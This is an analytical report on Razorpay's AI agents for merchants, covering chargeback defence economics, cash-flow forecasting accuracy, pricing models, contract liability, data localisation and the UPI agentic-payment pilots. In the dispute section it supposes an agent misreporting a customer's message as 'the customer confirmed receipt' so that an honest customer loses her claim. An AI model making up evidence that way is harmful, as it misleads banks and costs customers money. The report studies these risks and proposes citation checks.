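| Visa, 5% risk of losing at arbitration | 90% | 70% |

The merchant can avoid most of this risk by conceding before arbitration. For a ₹4,000 Visa payment, arbitration makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 93%, and it never makes sense if the merchant has to pay the fee even after a win. An agent that automatically contested every stage could cost the merchant more than 13 times the disputed amount. Merchants should therefore let the agent defend first chargebacks but require their approval before it continues.

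### Cheap defences and customers with just claims

When responding to a dispute costs less, merchants can make valid defences they used to abandon, but they can also profit from weak ones. Suppose a merchant contests 20 disputes of ₹4,000, each with a 5% chance of success. At ₹100 each, the responses cost ₹2,000, and the merchant wins one case on average, recovering ₹4,000. It comes out ₹2,000 ahead before any escalation fees, despite losing the other 19 cases. Most of the customers who won probably had a just claim, and the one who lost may have had one too.

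Even customers who win a dispute have to wait for the outcome. According to the Telr documentation, a contested chargeback typically takes 15 to 20 days for UPI and 30 to 45 days for cards, and pre-arbitration takes about as long again. If the bank sides with the merchant, it takes back the customer's provisional credit.

A language model adds the risk of persuasive errors. If the mixer's buyer wrote, "I received an email saying it was delivered, but there's nothing here," the agent might summarise this as "the customer confirmed receipt". If the bank reads only the summary, an honest customer could lose ₹4,000 because of a claim the agent made up. She can ask the bank to challenge the decision, but she may not know what the merchant submitted.

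Razorpay offers several safeguards. The agent works from the merchant's own records, the merchant can review each draft, and the audit trail should show what the agent sent. Razorpay also checks evidence before forwarding it, though it doesn't say how closely it compares the explanation with the attached documents. Juspay sends back proof that doesn't match the disputed amount, but that check wouldn't catch the false sentence about the mixer, because the amount is correct.

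A better check would require the draft to cite a passage in an attached document for every factual statement. The agent would have to quote the customer's message beside its claim that she confirmed receipt, and a reviewer could see the mistake in seconds. Merchants can also set the minimum chance of winning well above the break-even point, and instruct the agent never to contest a case when their own records support the customer. With these rules, they would lose a few profitable wins that they didn't deserve.

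### Is the win rate higher?

Razorpay promised a higher dispute win rate in its launch release but gave no figures to support it. On its product page, it promises "optimized evidence to maximize dispute win rates", again without a number of disputes or a comparison group, and it hasn't published a case study with either.

The claim also depends on what Razorpay counts. Suppose a shop receives 100 disputes, contests the 30 strongest and wins 15. Its agent then contests all 100 of the next batch and wins 25. The shop now wins 25% of all its disputes instead of 15%, but its win rate on the disputes it contests has fallen from 50% to 25%. Being selective can also give large companies high win rates. Stripe's *Turning disputes into recovered revenue* describes large businesses with dedicated dispute teams that win often but choose which cases to fight.

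Strubel and Chandy provide the best evidence that better documents help. On top of the 27-point difference for delivery confirmation, a map showing where the courier scanned the parcel added 15 points, and a signature added another two. For digital goods, logs showing that the customer used the product were associated with a 10-point higher rate. Proof of a full refund through Stripe was associated with a 63-point difference, compared with six points for refunds by other means, such as store credit. Strubel and Chandy suggest this is because banks can verify a refund on the card network but have no such record of store credit.

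These differences are correlations. A merchant can attach delivery confirmation only if the courier recorded a delivery, and merchants are more likely to be right in those cases anyway. The figures therefore probably overstate how much an agent could gain by adding documents. Strubel and Chandy work on Smart Disputes, which Stripe sells. They don't compare its responses with human-written ones.

They do show that many merchants have proof of delivery but don't submit it, mainly because their shipping and dispute records are in separate systems. Razorpay's agent could solve this problem. Suppose a shop has 100 non-delivery disputes and proof of delivery for 60 of them, but its staff attach it to only 30. An agent that attached it to the other 30 would win about eight more disputes if the proof accounted for the whole 27-point difference. At ₹4,000 per dispute, that would be worth about ₹32,000.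 A shop whose staff always attach the proof would save their time but gain little else.

A merchant can test this by randomly assigning disputes to the agent or to its staff and comparing the money recovered per dispute received, including disputes that nobody contested. The merchant should count a win only once the outcome is final, because the customer's bank can still take the dispute to pre-arbitration weeks after a successful defence.

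## Forecasting a merchant's cash flow

The Cashflow Forecaster agent estimates whether a merchant will have enough money for upcoming payments, for example when a ₹4,000 chargeback falls in the same week as wages. Razorpay promises that it will predict the merchant's cash position three to seven days ahead, with alerts for payroll risk, shortfalls and failures of payouts (payments the merchant makes, for example to suppliers or employees). As Razorpay describes it, the agent only informs the merchant, so its warnings have to be right and come early enough to act on.

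### Why sales and available cash differ

The standard settlement delay of two working days makes a merchant's income uneven even when its sales are steady. Suppose a shop takes ₹120,000 online every day, and the banks close for both days of a weekend. Thursday's takings arrive on Monday, and Friday's, Saturday's and Sunday's all arrive on Tuesday. If the shop pays wages on Monday evening, it has received one day's takings since the weekend, compared with four if it pays them on Tuesday evening.

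The delay also varies between merchants. Razorpay settles in-person payments after one working day, but gives an example of foreign payments that take seven days. The schedule can depend on the merchant's line of business and how risky the merchant seems. The Reserve Bank of India used to suggest settlement within one day, but dropped that suggestion in 2025, according to Vinod Kothari Consultants' *Key Highlights of PA Directions, 2025* (2025). A forecaster therefore needs each merchant's own schedule.

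Refunds and chargebacks reduce the balance days or months after the sale. Supplier bills, payroll and tax fall due regardless of how much the shop sold that week. Growth can also leave a shop short of cash, because the shop pays for festival stock in September and sells it in October. Harshil Mathur, Razorpay's chief executive, similarly described small merchants as spending all their cash flow on inventory in Inc42's *Razorpay’s Biggest Bet*.

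Businesses that sell on credit also have to wait for customers to pay their invoices. Razorpay cites a government estimate that India's small and medium businesses are owed more than ₹8.1 trillion in late payments.

### What the agent can and can't see

Razorpay's records show captured payments, refunds, disputes and upcoming settlements. They are especially useful for forecasting the next two working days, because customers have already paid the money that will arrive then. Forecasts further ahead depend on sales that haven't happened yet.

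To forecast outgoing payments, the agent could use the connectors to the accounting programs Tally and QuickBooks, which hold supplier bills and unpaid invoices. This works only if the books are up to date. If an accountant enters a shop's bills at the end of the month, a forecast made on the 12th will leave most of them out.

Bank data would add the actual balance, rent and loan instalments. RazorpayX, Razorpay's business-banking arm, launched a separate product, Cashflow Insights, on 1 June 2026. According to Razorpay, it shows account balances, incoming payments and how long the money is likely to last. At launch it was in beta for Connected Banking+ customers. Razorpay hasn't explained whether the Agent Studio forecaster uses the same data. The promised alerts about payout failures suggest that the forecaster has access to at least the payouts made through Razorpay.

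Merchants may need to watch tax payments more closely. Razorpay's *Business Banking Reimagined in the Agentic Era* lists an agent that would calculate and pay tax deducted at source as "upcoming", so the forecaster may not include these payments yet.

The forecast could be wrong in either direction for merchants that use several banks or payment companies. If a shop collects 40% of its sales through another payment aggregator, a forecast that leaves out this income may warn of a shortfall that never comes. If a loan instalment leaves an account at another bank, the forecast may miss a real shortfall. It may also leave out cash on delivery.

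Even a complete bank record can be hard to interpret. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) studied business transactions at Slope, an American lender, where about a third of incoming money arrived as generic transfers. A monthly transfer might be a customer's payment, a loan or the owner's money. A forecast that counts a one-off loan as regular income will include it again the next month.

### The basic sum

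The forecast itself needs only addition and subtraction:

future balance = present balance + expected settlements + other receipts − refunds − disputes − scheduled payments

The software must count each refund and dispute only once. If Razorpay deducts a refund before settling the money, the expected settlement is already smaller, and subtracting the refund again would make the forecast too low.

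In an invented example, a merchant has ₹500,000 in hand and expects to receive a settlement of ₹120,000, after refunds and disputes, on each of the next four days. It must pay ₹900,000 in wages on day four. The table shows its balance at the end of each day if settlements are as expected and if they are 20% lower.

| Day | Expected balance | Balance if settlements are 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹620,000 | ₹596,000 |
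| 2 | ₹740,000 | ₹692,000 |
| 3 | ₹860,000 | ₹788,000 |
| 4, after payroll | ₹80,000 | −₹16,000 |

A merchant who sees only a single forecast of ₹80,000 has little reason to worry. If settlements could plausibly be 20% higher or lower, the balance could be anywhere from −₹16,000 to ₹176,000, and the merchant has a reason to arrange extra money. A probability would help further, because a 2% chance of missing payroll calls for a different response from a 30% chance.

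The range should reflect the data the agent already has. If all four days are working days and the merchant makes the forecast at the close of business the day before, customers have already paid the money due on days one and two. Only the ₹240,000 due on days three and four depends on new sales, which would have to fall by a third to use up the ₹80,000. Razorpay's records would show any drop in sales before the forecast.

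Timing is a bigger danger here. If the merchant's bank rejects the settlement due on day four, the merchant is ₹40,000 short even though its sales were as expected. A range based only on past sales would not account for this shortfall.

An early warning gives the merchant time to move money from another account or ask a supplier to wait for payment. The merchant could also use Razorpay's instant settlement, since about two days' takings would still be unsettled on payday. But Razorpay activates that feature only after a request to its support team, so a warning on the morning of payday might come too late.

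### How to test a cash forecast

A fair way to test a forecaster is to run it on past dates, using only the data available on each date, and compare its forecasts with what happened. The results should show the error separately for each number of days ahead. A forecaster that reads captured payments should do well for tomorrow, and averaging the errors for all days would hide how weak the day-seven forecast is.

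Errors in rupees are more informative than percentages when the balance is close to zero. In the example, the forecast balance was ₹80,000 and the actual balance was −₹16,000, an error of ₹96,000. That is 600% of the size of the final balance but only 25% of the ₹384,000 that arrived, so a company could make the same forecast look terrible or fairly good by choosing which percentage to report.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a cash-flow forecast because the merchant mostly wants to know about shortfalls. A forecast can miss a shortfall or warn of one that doesn't happen. Suppose a merchant runs short on 10 days out of 100, and the agent warns it about 12 days and is right about seven. The agent misses three shortfalls and raises five false alarms. It is right on 92 days overall, but an agent that never gave a warning would be right on 90.

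Missing payroll usually costs more than moving money unnecessarily, so some false alarms are acceptable. But a merchant who gets too many will stop reading the alerts.

Forecast ranges need the same check as the dispute agent's estimated chances of winning. An 80% range should contain the actual balance about 80 times in 100. The range must also be narrow enough to be useful. A range from −₹1 million to ₹2 million would nearly always contain the actual balance, but it would be too wide to help the merchant.

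### Language models against numerical forecasting methods

Recent research provides fairly clear evidence against asking a language model to predict numbers from past figures alone. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with models trained specifically to forecast numerical series, using 10,000 cases from 20 datasets. Its score divides each method's error by that of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the previous cycle, such as using last Tuesday's takings as the forecast for this Tuesday. A score below 1 means the method had a lower error than the seasonal naive forecast.

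| Method | Information | Short forecasts | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Past figures | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TimesFM-3, a numerical model | Past figures | 0.750 | 0.780 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past figures | 0.967 | 1.109 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past figures | 0.851 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Past figures and a description of the future | 0.538 | 0.781 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Past figures and a description of the future | 0.417 | 0.565 |
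| MoiraiAgent | Past figures and a description of the future | 0.398 | 0.497 |

Given only past figures, Claude Opus 4.8 barely beat the naive method on short forecasts and did worse than it overall. Liu and colleagues kept only cases that leading numerical models had found difficult, which makes this result more striking. Even the short forecasts covered at least 30 steps, so the results may not carry over exactly to a week of daily balances.

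Both language models improved greatly when they received a description of what would happen, but the descriptions were based on the actual outcome and included the highest and lowest future values. No merchant has information that good, so the gains are a generous estimate of how much a merchant's note about a planned sale would help a model. MoiraiAgent, which did best, combined GPT-5.6 Sol with a numerical forecasting model and tools for running code.

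*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability with simulated data centres, power grids, roads and water networks. The models saw how past events had changed a series of numbers, then predicted the effect of another event. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 72.5% lower than the naive method's, compared with 61–65% lower for the best numerical models. All the models did much worse when the new event went beyond anything in the history. A cash-flow agent might therefore handle another 10% sale well but struggle with a merchant's first 40% sale, when a good forecast could matter most.

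Other studies support the use of specialised methods for the numbers. In *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026), numerical models took the top six places, and direct prediction by language models remained difficult. In *TimeSeriesScientist* (2025), an agent built on the older model GPT-4o beat statistical methods on most datasets, especially over longer periods, but simple linear regression matched or slightly beat it over short ones. A three-to-seven-day forecast is short, so Razorpay should at least compare its agent with simple methods like regression. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) finds mixed evidence on what language models add to numerical forecasting, partly because studies use different methods.

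Small businesses may also have little history to forecast from. *Financial Management System for SMEs* (Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa, 2025) describes a forecaster that doesn't use a language model. It calculates different kinds of income and expense separately and adds them up. With nine months of history, its average error over the next three months was 13.06%, compared with 14.29% for Prophet, a widely used statistical method. With only one month of history, its error over the next 11 months was 11.85%, compared with 159.40% for Prophet. Part of the test data came from simulated freelancers, whose regular project work suited the method, so a shop shouldn't expect the same accuracy. Still, adding up known bills and income is a sensible way to start when a business has little history.

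### The number and the explanation

A language model can help a cash-flow agent without producing the forecast. Wu and Huang use one to label each bank transaction with the other party and the type of payment. A separate, much smaller model then predicts the amount of the next payment and gives a probability for each possible date and for no payment at all. It learns calendar patterns such as paying wages on the 1st and 15th, which their older system treated as an irregular two-week cycle. The new system nearly doubled the older one's one-day timing accuracy, but improved a combined measure of missed payments and false predictions by only 6.7%.

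The language model can also explain the forecast to the merchant, but a convincing explanation doesn't make the forecast right, and the explanation can be wrong even when the forecast is correct. In the payroll example, the balance falls to ₹80,000 because ₹900,000 leaves the account on day four. If the model writes that the balance is falling because sales are slowing, the merchant might cut prices for no reason.

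The agent can reduce this risk by linking every cause it mentions to an amount in the sum. The system built by Małkus and colleagues shows users how much each part contributes to the forecast and marks the invoices likely to arrive late. The startup that used it reported that users preferred cautious, short-term forecasts whose reasoning they could inspect.

Deciding how to act on a forecast is a separate task from making one. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, gave OpenAI's o3 model simple versions of decisions a bank's cash manager makes. In one, it had $10 available, two payments of $1 waiting and a possible urgent payment of $10 to come. The model delayed the small payments to keep money for the urgent one. Its choices were generally prudent, though slightly less consistent in more complicated cases. The researchers supplied the balances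 and the likelihood of future payments, so the experiment did not test the model's ability to forecast.

### What Razorpay has disclosed

Razorpay hasn't disclosed how its forecaster works or how accurate it is. Its launch release said only that the agent "predicts cashflow patterns" and finds possible liquidity gaps. Inc42 reported that the agent analyses payment patterns. It's unclear from either description whether Claude or a separate model predicts the numbers, or whether merchants get a range or a single figure. Razorpay says it tracks its agents' outcomes and errors internally, but it hasn't published any for the forecaster.

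The answer would also matter if Razorpay lets merchants choose their AI model, as Mathur told Inc42 it plans to do. A cheaper language model might produce worse forecasts if it predicts the numbers itself, but the merchant might lose very little if the model only explains them.

Merchants can test the agent by saving each day's forecast and comparing it with the actual balance and with a simple spreadsheet forecast. The 30-day trial for early partners is too short to test payroll warnings properly, because a business that pays wages monthly would usually have only one payday in that time.

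## Price, data and liability in the merchant's contract

Razorpay's free trial for early partners has a credit limit as well as a 30-day limit. Razorpay says the credit is enough to run agents on real transactions but doesn't disclose the amount. A shop with many disputes could use up its credit in the first week, and its dashboard would then show "Agent requires action". After the trial, the merchant pays under the standard terms of July 2026, which also determine where its customers' data may go and how much the merchant can claim if an agent makes an expensive mistake.

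### Three ways to charge

Each agent's provider sets the price. The provider can charge a fee per action, such as handling a dispute, a flat monthly fee, or a fee only when the agent delivers a measurable result. Razorpay promises to show merchants the price before they install an agent, but neither its product page nor the terms list any prices. The terms refer to an order form or price schedule instead.

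The pricing model affects which work the provider wants to do. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dispute agent costs its provider ₹20 per case to run. If the provider charges ₹100 per dispute, it earns ₹80 on each additional case, and the merchant comes out ahead if the average recovery exceeds ₹100. If the merchant has already paid a flat monthly fee, the provider loses ₹20 on each additional case and the merchant keeps all the money recovered. If the provider charges 20% of the money recovered, the merchant keeps 80%, and the provider makes a profit only if the average recovery exceeds ₹100.

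| Dispute | Average recovery | Per use: provider / merchant | Subscription: provider / merchant | By outcome: provider / merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ₹4,000, 50% chance of winning | ₹2,000 | +₹80 / +₹1,900 | −₹20 / +₹2,000 | +₹380 / +₹1,600 |
| ₹200, 40% chance | ₹80 | +₹80 / −₹20 | −₹20 / +₹80 | −₹4 / +₹64 |
| ₹2,000, 2% chance | ₹40 | +₹80 / −₹60 | −₹20 / +₹40 | −₹12 / +₹32 |

A provider that charges per use profits from all three disputes, although the merchant loses money on two of them. A provider that charges a subscription saves money by doing less, perhaps by using a cheaper model or searching fewer records for evidence, but it still has to do enough to keep the merchant from cancelling. A provider paid by outcome has a strong reason to win the ₹4,000 dispute but would rather skip the ₹200 one, even though the merchant has a decent case.

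Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, moved to outcome pricing and told Stripe that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates". In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's managers added that charging per conversation had turned sales talks into arguments about how low the price could go. Stripe supplied Intercom's billing system, so both companies have an interest in a favourable account. Fin's results are also easier to check than those of some Razorpay agents. A business can read a conversation and judge whether Fin answered the question, but it can't tell from a recovered purchase whether the customer would have come back anyway.

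Citi's *Pricing agentic AI* describes outcome pricing as moving the financial risk to the vendor, because the buyer pays only for success. Razorpay's merchants keep some of that risk, because they pay the extra charges for calls, texts and emails even if nobody buys.

Citi also quotes Nikola Mrkšić, chief executive of the voice-agent company PolyAI, as saying that a vendor needs to model a customer's costs to set an outcome price, and that customers don't always want to share the data. Razorpay already sees its merchants' payments, refunds and disputes, so it should be able to set outcome prices more easily than an outside startup could.

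### Bills after the free period

Under the terms, Razorpay may waive fees for initial access and withdraw the waiver later. It must give at least 30 days' written notice before revising its fees, and a merchant who keeps using the agents after the change accepts the new price. The waiver is unlikely to last, since Inc42 describes the agents as a way to open new revenue streams before Razorpay goes public.

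Razorpay bills monthly and adds goods and services tax. Merchants have ten days from the invoice date to contest a bill, after which it counts as accepted. That is a short time to check an outcome-based fee, since a bank can reopen a dispute weeks after the merchant first wins it. Razorpay may charge 1.5% a month on overdue amounts, compounded monthly, which comes to about 19.6% a year.

### Which Razorpay company signs the contract?

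The merchant's contract for Agent Studio is with Razorpay Software Limited, which states in the terms that it provides only software and technology services and has no licence to operate a payment system or a bank. The licensed company is Razorpay Payments Private Limited, which Razorpay's *Corporate Information* identifies as a payment aggregator authorised by the Reserve Bank.

Razorpay Software used to run the payment business. According to a public notice from Razorpay, the Reserve Bank approved on 29 October 2025 the transfer of that business to Razorpay Payments, effective 1 January 2026. Razorpay (2026) announced on 22 January that it held authorisations for online, in-store and cross-border payments.

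The contract appears to contain a drafting error. It names Razorpay Software but gives the registration number U62099KA2024PTC188982, which the notice and the corporate page both list for Razorpay Payments. The notice lists Razorpay Software's number as U72200KA2013PLC097389. The name is probably right and the number wrong, because "PTC" marks a private company, which doesn't fit the name Razorpay Software Limited, and the statement about having no licence fits only Razorpay Software. A merchant signing a large order should still ask for a corrected copy, because it needs to know which company it could sue.

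The separation matters because Razorpay Payments handles the money under the Reserve Bank's supervision, while Razorpay Software's agents read the records and send instructions.

If a settlement of ₹120,000 never arrives, the merchant's complaint is against Razorpay Payments, under the ordinary payment agreement and the Reserve Bank's rules. If an agent refunds ₹5,000 to the wrong customer, Razorpay Payments may only have carried out an instruction given with the merchant's authority. The merchant would then have to claim against Razorpay Software, under terms that protect it much less.

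The terms class payment processors among the "Authorized Data Sources" from which agents fetch information, and Razorpay Software disclaims liability for anything an agent does based on information from these sources. Dispute, subscription and settlement agents get nearly all their information from them. A merchant that suffers a loss because of an error in Razorpay Payments' records would have to seek compensation under its agreement with Razorpay Payments, even though the two companies share an address and a brand.

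### Where the customer's data goes

Before the July terms, Razorpay told merchants in its explainer that "Merchant data never leaves Razorpay's systems." Clause 6.10 of the July terms, however, allows Razorpay to send merchant data to model providers and other subcontractors that process it outside India, and the merchant expressly consents to this.

The explainer's promise was already hard to take literally, because the explainer also described agents that used ElevenLabs for speech and WhatsApp for messages, and made an exception for connectors the merchant had authorised. Razorpay may have meant that it controlled the whole process, including its suppliers' work. The July documents are the better guide for merchants because they are newer and form the contract.

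The personal data listed in Razorpay's privacy policy includes names, addresses, phone numbers, shopping carts, chargeback evidence and recordings of both sides of phone calls. Razorpay says it will not use the recordings to create voiceprints that identify people. It also promises to send model providers only the data a task requires, and to bind them to equivalent data-protection duties. The ban on training foundation models with merchants' data is looser, since it applies "where applicable" and "other than as permitted".

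To decide how to handle the dispute over the undelivered mixer, a model needs the courier's delivery record and the customer's later question about the jar, but it may not need her phone number or full name. Software could replace those details with placeholders and restore them in the finished reply. Razorpay doesn't disclose whether it does this.

Razorpay's register of model providers also lists the data each receives and the regions where they process it. Neither the terms nor the policy names a provider. Razorpay may run some models entirely in India, but a merchant would have to check the register to know.

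### Storage in India and processing abroad

The July terms also require Razorpay to store in India any data from sources regulated by the Reserve Bank. This can still allow processing abroad. For example, the agent could keep the payment record on a server in Mumbai, send a copy to a model in another country and receive an answer seconds later. If the model provider then deleted its copy, the only stored record would be in India.

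The Reserve Bank's April 2018 storage rule is stricter than the contract's wording. It requires payment companies to keep full payment data *only* in India, with an exception for the foreign part of cross-border payments. In 2019 guidance, the Reserve Bank explained that companies may process payments abroad if they delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. The guidance also allows access to the data stored in India at any time for related work such as chargebacks.

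Deletion is the difficult part because model providers often keep prompts and answers for a period to investigate misuse, unless the customer arranges otherwise. If a provider abroad kept for a week a prompt containing a customer's name, UPI transaction number and payment amount, the data would still be stored in India, as the contract requires, but also abroad. To satisfy the stricter rule, Razorpay would need an agreement that the provider delete data quickly, a model hosted in India, or prompts without payment data. It hasn't disclosed which it uses.

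The reach of the 2018 rule is less clear. The rule applies to payment companies, which must also ensure that their suppliers comply. Razorpay Software could argue that it fetches the records for the merchant, under the merchant's authority, and that this isn't payment processing. But the records come from Razorpay Payments, a regulated company in the same group, and a regulator might not accept that moving them to a sister company puts them outside the rule.

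Under clause 6.10, a merchant subject to data-localisation rules must decide whether the agents suit its use and limit the data it exposes to them. A large lender can consult its lawyers and demand details from Razorpay, but a headphone shop has little chance of judging how a foreign model provider deletes its logs.

Razorpay must store the mixer's payment record in India because the record comes from a regulated source. The storage clause wouldn't cover the customer's question about the jar if that question came from the shop's own message system, which the Reserve Bank doesn't regulate.

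### Who is responsible to the customer?

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 distinguishes between a "data fiduciary", which decides why and how to use personal data, and a "data processor", which handles the data on the fiduciary's behalf. Razorpay's terms make the merchant the fiduciary for its customers' data and Razorpay Software the processor, so the merchant has to answer the customer.

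If the mixer's buyer wants to see or delete her data, she should ask the merchant. If she contacts Razorpay instead, it will normally refer her to the merchant, though it must help the merchant respond. If data leaks, Razorpay must tell the merchant without undue delay so that the merchant can notify the Data Protection Board and the affected customers. The Act holds a fiduciary responsible for its processor's handling of data regardless of their contract, and allows penalties of up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for failing to take reasonable security precautions.

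Most of these duties haven't started yet. Under the Indian government's November 2025 timetable, the provisions on the Data Protection Board took effect at once. Those on registering consent managers take effect in November 2026, and the main duties and customer rights in May 2027. Razorpay's policy already cites the later sections, so merchants have some of these protections by contract before they have them by law. Until May 2027, section 43A of the Information Technology Act lets people claim compensation when a company's negligent security for sensitive data, such as card or bank details, causes them a loss. The claim could be against Razorpay as well as the shop, because liability depends on who controlled the computer system.

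The 2023 Act permits transfers abroad except to countries that the government restricts. It leaves stricter rules for particular industries in force, so a transfer can comply with the Act and still break the Reserve Bank's storage rule.

Razorpay's description of itself as a mere processor is also open to question. Under clause 6.1, the merchant authorises it to use customer data to provide the agents and to help Razorpay Software and its affiliates offer "insights, value added services, and marketing". A company that uses a shop's customer list to market its own group's services is pursuing its own purpose, which is what a fiduciary does. The terms treat the merchant's acceptance as an instruction to Razorpay, but a regulator could look instead at what the company does with the data.

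This clause also creates a problem for merchants, who warrant that their customers have consented to the disclosure of their data for all the purposes in the terms. A shop whose privacy notice covers payments and delivery but not marketing by its payment company's affiliates could breach that warranty on the day it switches on an agent, even if Razorpay never sends an advertisement.

### When an agent loses the merchant's money

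Razorpay Software promises to provide its services with reasonable skill and care and to maintain appropriate security. Otherwise it supplies the agents "as is" and does not promise that their output will be accurate or that the service will stay available. It tells merchants to verify outputs before relying on them for important business decisions, and excludes liability for losses from unverified outputs.

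A merchant can realistically check an agent's output when the agent drafts a reply and waits for approval. Checking is much harder when the agent sends refunds on its own, which is the kind of work that saves the most time. If a merchant chooses full automation, Razorpay may treat every mistake as reliance on an unverified output.

If a merchant gets past that obstacle, two more clauses limit its claim. Clause 13.2 excludes lost profits, revenue, business, data and reputation. Clause 13.1 caps Razorpay's total liability at the fees the merchant paid in the month immediately before the event that caused the loss.

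If an agent wrongly makes 50 refunds of ₹900 each, the merchant loses ₹45,000. Razorpay might argue that this is lost revenue and that it owes nothing. The merchant could answer that its loss is direct because the money had already reached its account. Even if the merchant wins that argument and proves that Razorpay failed to use reasonable care, the cap applies. A merchant that paid ₹5,000 in the previous month could recover at most that amount, or 11% of its loss.

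The liability cap counts only fees paid, so it may be zero for a merchant with a fee waiver. It could also be zero for paying merchants. Razorpay bills monthly for services already provided, so a merchant in its first month may not have paid its first invoice. A merchant that paid for a year in advance in July might have paid nothing in the month before an error in October. Razorpay could avoid these results by counting the monthly value of the service or by setting a minimum sum.

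The cap doesn't apply to fraud or to liability that the law doesn't allow a company to exclude. These exceptions refer only to clause 13.1, so on a literal reading, clause 13.2 would still prevent a merchant that proved fraud from claiming lost revenue. A court might refuse to enforce that result, but the merchant would have to bring the case in Bengaluru, because the terms give the courts there exclusive jurisdiction.

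The cap would matter even more after a data leak. Once the main duties take effect, the merchant, as fiduciary, could face a penalty of crores of rupees, but it might be able to recover only a month's fees under its contract with the processor that caused the leak.

### The merchant's promise to cover Razorpay

The merchant's liability to Razorpay Software has no cap. The merchant must indemnify the company, which means covering its losses and legal costs, for claims that result from the merchant's breach of the terms or the law. This clause could apply if an agent calls a customer without valid consent, because the merchant is responsible for that consent.

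The indemnity also covers "any third-party claims arising from End Customer Data provided by the Merchant", with no exception for claims caused by Razorpay's own failure. If a fault in Razorpay's system exposed customers' bank details and they sued Razorpay, the company could try to make the merchant that supplied the data pay. The merchant could argue that Razorpay had broken its own promise to keep the data secure, and might well win. An exception for Razorpay's fault would have prevented this dispute.

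Razorpay gives the merchant no indemnity in return. The terms exclude features in beta or early access from the "indemnity provisions". Since the only indemnity is the one the merchant gives, this exclusion appears to protect the merchant, which Razorpay probably didn't intend.

### Who is accountable for an agent's mistakes?

Razorpay's explainer makes each agent's provider accountable for that agent's results. The dispute and cash-flow agents have no named partner, so their provider is presumably Razorpay itself. If the dispute agent conceded a good case, the terms would cap Razorpay's compensation at a month's fees, which may be less than a merchant who had read only the explainer would expect.

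For abandoned purchases, the answer is less clear, because either of Razorpay's partners, Nugget or SuperU, might count as the provider. The explainer also doesn't specify who a provider is accountable to. Accountability could mean that Razorpay will remove a bad agent from the marketplace, or that the merchant can claim money from the company that made it. To claim under a contract, the merchant would need one with Nugget or SuperU, and Razorpay's standard terms don't create one. Merchants should find out whether they will have one before installing an agent.

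Some of Razorpay's terms are ordinary for business software. Suppliers commonly exclude lost profits and decline to promise error-free results. But they often cap their liability at 12 months' fees, with a higher limit for data breaches, and many agree to defend customers against claims that the software infringes intellectual property. A 12-month cap would be ₹60,000 for the merchant paying ₹5,000 a month, enough to cover the ₹45,000 of mistaken refunds.

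Razorpay has a reasonable argument for some limit on its liability. It can't insure a merchant against every bad refund for ₹5,000 a month, especially when the merchant decides how much an agent may spend without approval. But the usual limits were developed for software that mostly stores information or makes calculations for people to use. An agent that starts refunds can lose many times its monthly fee in one run, so a cap based on the amount it may move would fit the risk better than one based on its price.

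Large merchants may be able to negotiate this, since signed order forms are part of the agreement. A small shop that accepts the terms on the website will probably have to protect itself through the agent's settings. If Razorpay lets the shop cap refunds made without approval at ₹5,000 a day, and the shop checks its account every evening, it can limit the loss from a mistake to roughly the amount it could hope to recover.

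## How the merchant agents relate to the UPI payment pilot in Claude

Almost three weeks before it announced Agent Studio, Razorpay demonstrated an agent that works for the customer instead of the merchant. On 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Razorpay and NPCI announced a pilot that lets people order and pay without leaving a conversation with Claude. Razorpay (2026) named the food-delivery services Zomato and Swiggy and the grocery service Zepto as participating merchants. It said the pilot was open to "a small group of users".

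### The earlier pilot in ChatGPT

Razorpay and NPCI had piloted something similar with OpenAI in October 2025, letting customers shop at the online grocer BigBasket from inside ChatGPT. In Razorpay's example, a customer asks for the ingredients of a Thai vegetable curry for four, and the agent searches BigBasket's catalogue, shows some products and places the order after one confirmation.

PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India* described the ChatGPT pilot as a private beta that used UPI Circle. This feature lets an account holder share limited payment access with someone else, such as a family member. NPCI opened it to devices and software on 8 October 2025. According to Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025), linked software can spend up to ₹5,000 per payment and ₹15,000 a month, but no more than ₹5,000 in total in the first 24 hours.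 The customer's bank must check the identity of the user and the device before each debit.

Razorpay named a different feature, UPI Reserve Pay, for the Claude pilot. The customer gives permission to a merchant, rather than to a piece of software as with UPI Circle, so her bank knows that Swiggy may take her money but not necessarily that Claude placed the order.

### How UPI Reserve Pay works

The Reserve Bank of India announced the underlying feature as "single block, multiple debits", and Inc42's *UPI To Soon Have Single-Block-And-Multiple Debits Functionality* reported that the bank expected it to help with online shopping and buying securities. A payment works like this:

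1. The customer chooses an amount to reserve for one merchant and approves it with her UPI PIN. Her bank blocks the money, which stays in her account but which she can't spend elsewhere.
2. The merchant fills an order and debits its exact price from the blocked money. The customer doesn't enter her PIN again.
3. The merchant can repeat this for further orders until the money runs out or the block expires.
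4. The bank releases whatever is left.

If a customer reserves ₹3,000 with Swiggy and orders dinners for ₹880 and ₹1,200, she has ₹920 left in the reserve. If she orders nothing more, she gets the ₹920 back when the block expires.

A debit under a subscription mandate can fail because the account is empty, but with Reserve Pay the money is already set aside. Reserve Pay also doesn't require 24-hour notice before a debit, according to *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* from Pine Labs, another Indian payments company. Setu, which supplies payment software, explains that a related one-time block needs no such notice because the customer consented to the payment by allowing the block. The customer is notified when the merchant takes money, but by then she can no longer refuse the debit.

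Razorpay's *UPI Reserve Pay* gives a standard limit of ₹10,000 per block and a maximum of 90 days. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, reported the same limits in September and said they might change for payments by AI agents.

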